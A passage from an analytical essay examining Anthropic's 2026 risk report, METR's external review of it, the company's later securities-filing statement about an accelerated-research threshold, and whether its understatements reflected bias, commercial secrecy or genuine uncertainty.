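In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

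The power to veto publication could make the published reviews look more favorable than the full set. In the spring, though, Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR could also disclose any redactions. For the November study, Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but paid it no money, so METR did not depend on a fee as the auditors in Gujarat did. It did depend on Anthropic for access, which gave it some reason to be gentle if it wanted to be invited back. METR's willingness to contradict the August report suggests that this did not stop it from criticizing the company.

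Under Anthropic's own rules, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that oversees some of the company's decisions, can ask for an external review of a risk report even if the company doesn't invite one. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so in August and thought it should next time. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk teams have.

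### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

In early November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it stated in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated research. METR's two documents followed a few days later. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

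The policy allows this, because either an observation or an expectation is enough. Choosing this basis also meant that Anthropic didn't have to concede that its August statement had been wrong. Four days earlier, Cotra had argued that, based on METR's findings, the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. However, METR compared recent progress with the average pace over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of those months, METR's ratio would be higher than the one the policy calls for.

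The order of events suggests that the outside review influenced Anthropic, but new internal results may have done so. In this case the company's lawyers also had a financial reason to favor disclosure, since investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of such a filing. Faster research also appeals to investors, so it isn't clear that Anthropic ever stood to gain commercially from understating it.

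### Bias, secrecy or uncertainty

Most of the errors METR found made the risk look smaller. Anthropic followed up only with the worried employees, counted a missing answer as a no, and described a factor of about two as less than two. Although honest mistakes should fall in both directions, METR was bound to find mainly errors in this one because it was reviewing an argument that the risk was low. In August, Anthropic also moved two ratings in the more worrying direction without waiting for a reviewer to insist, which a company determined to look safe would have avoided.

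Commercial secrecy explains the November redactions fairly well. Information about which methods speed up research would help competitors, and Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion less comfortable than its own. The redactions left the public with a weaker case for acceleration than METR had seen, which would suit a company that wanted to play down the danger. However, the redacted evidence did not all support acceleration. METR described much of it as open to several interpretations, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it included the analysis of what might slow progress down.

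Uncertainty probably explains most of the disagreement over the number. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and people without Anthropic's commercial stake had guessed even lower. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. If outsiders underestimated the acceleration by more than the company did, commercial incentives can't be the main reason for the underestimates.

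Neither secrecy nor uncertainty explains the wording of the August report very well. "Roughly two" would have helped competitors no more than "not yet by a factor of 2", and it would have conveyed the uncertainty better. The private document also expressed more concern than the public one, as we would expect if an organization were overstating its safety. No such pair of documents has turned up for Challenger. The gap at Anthropic was small, a few hundredths in the estimate and one omitted caveat, and it could have been careless drafting. But it occurred right at a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, much as the pollution auditors in Gujarat placed most of their readings just under the limit.
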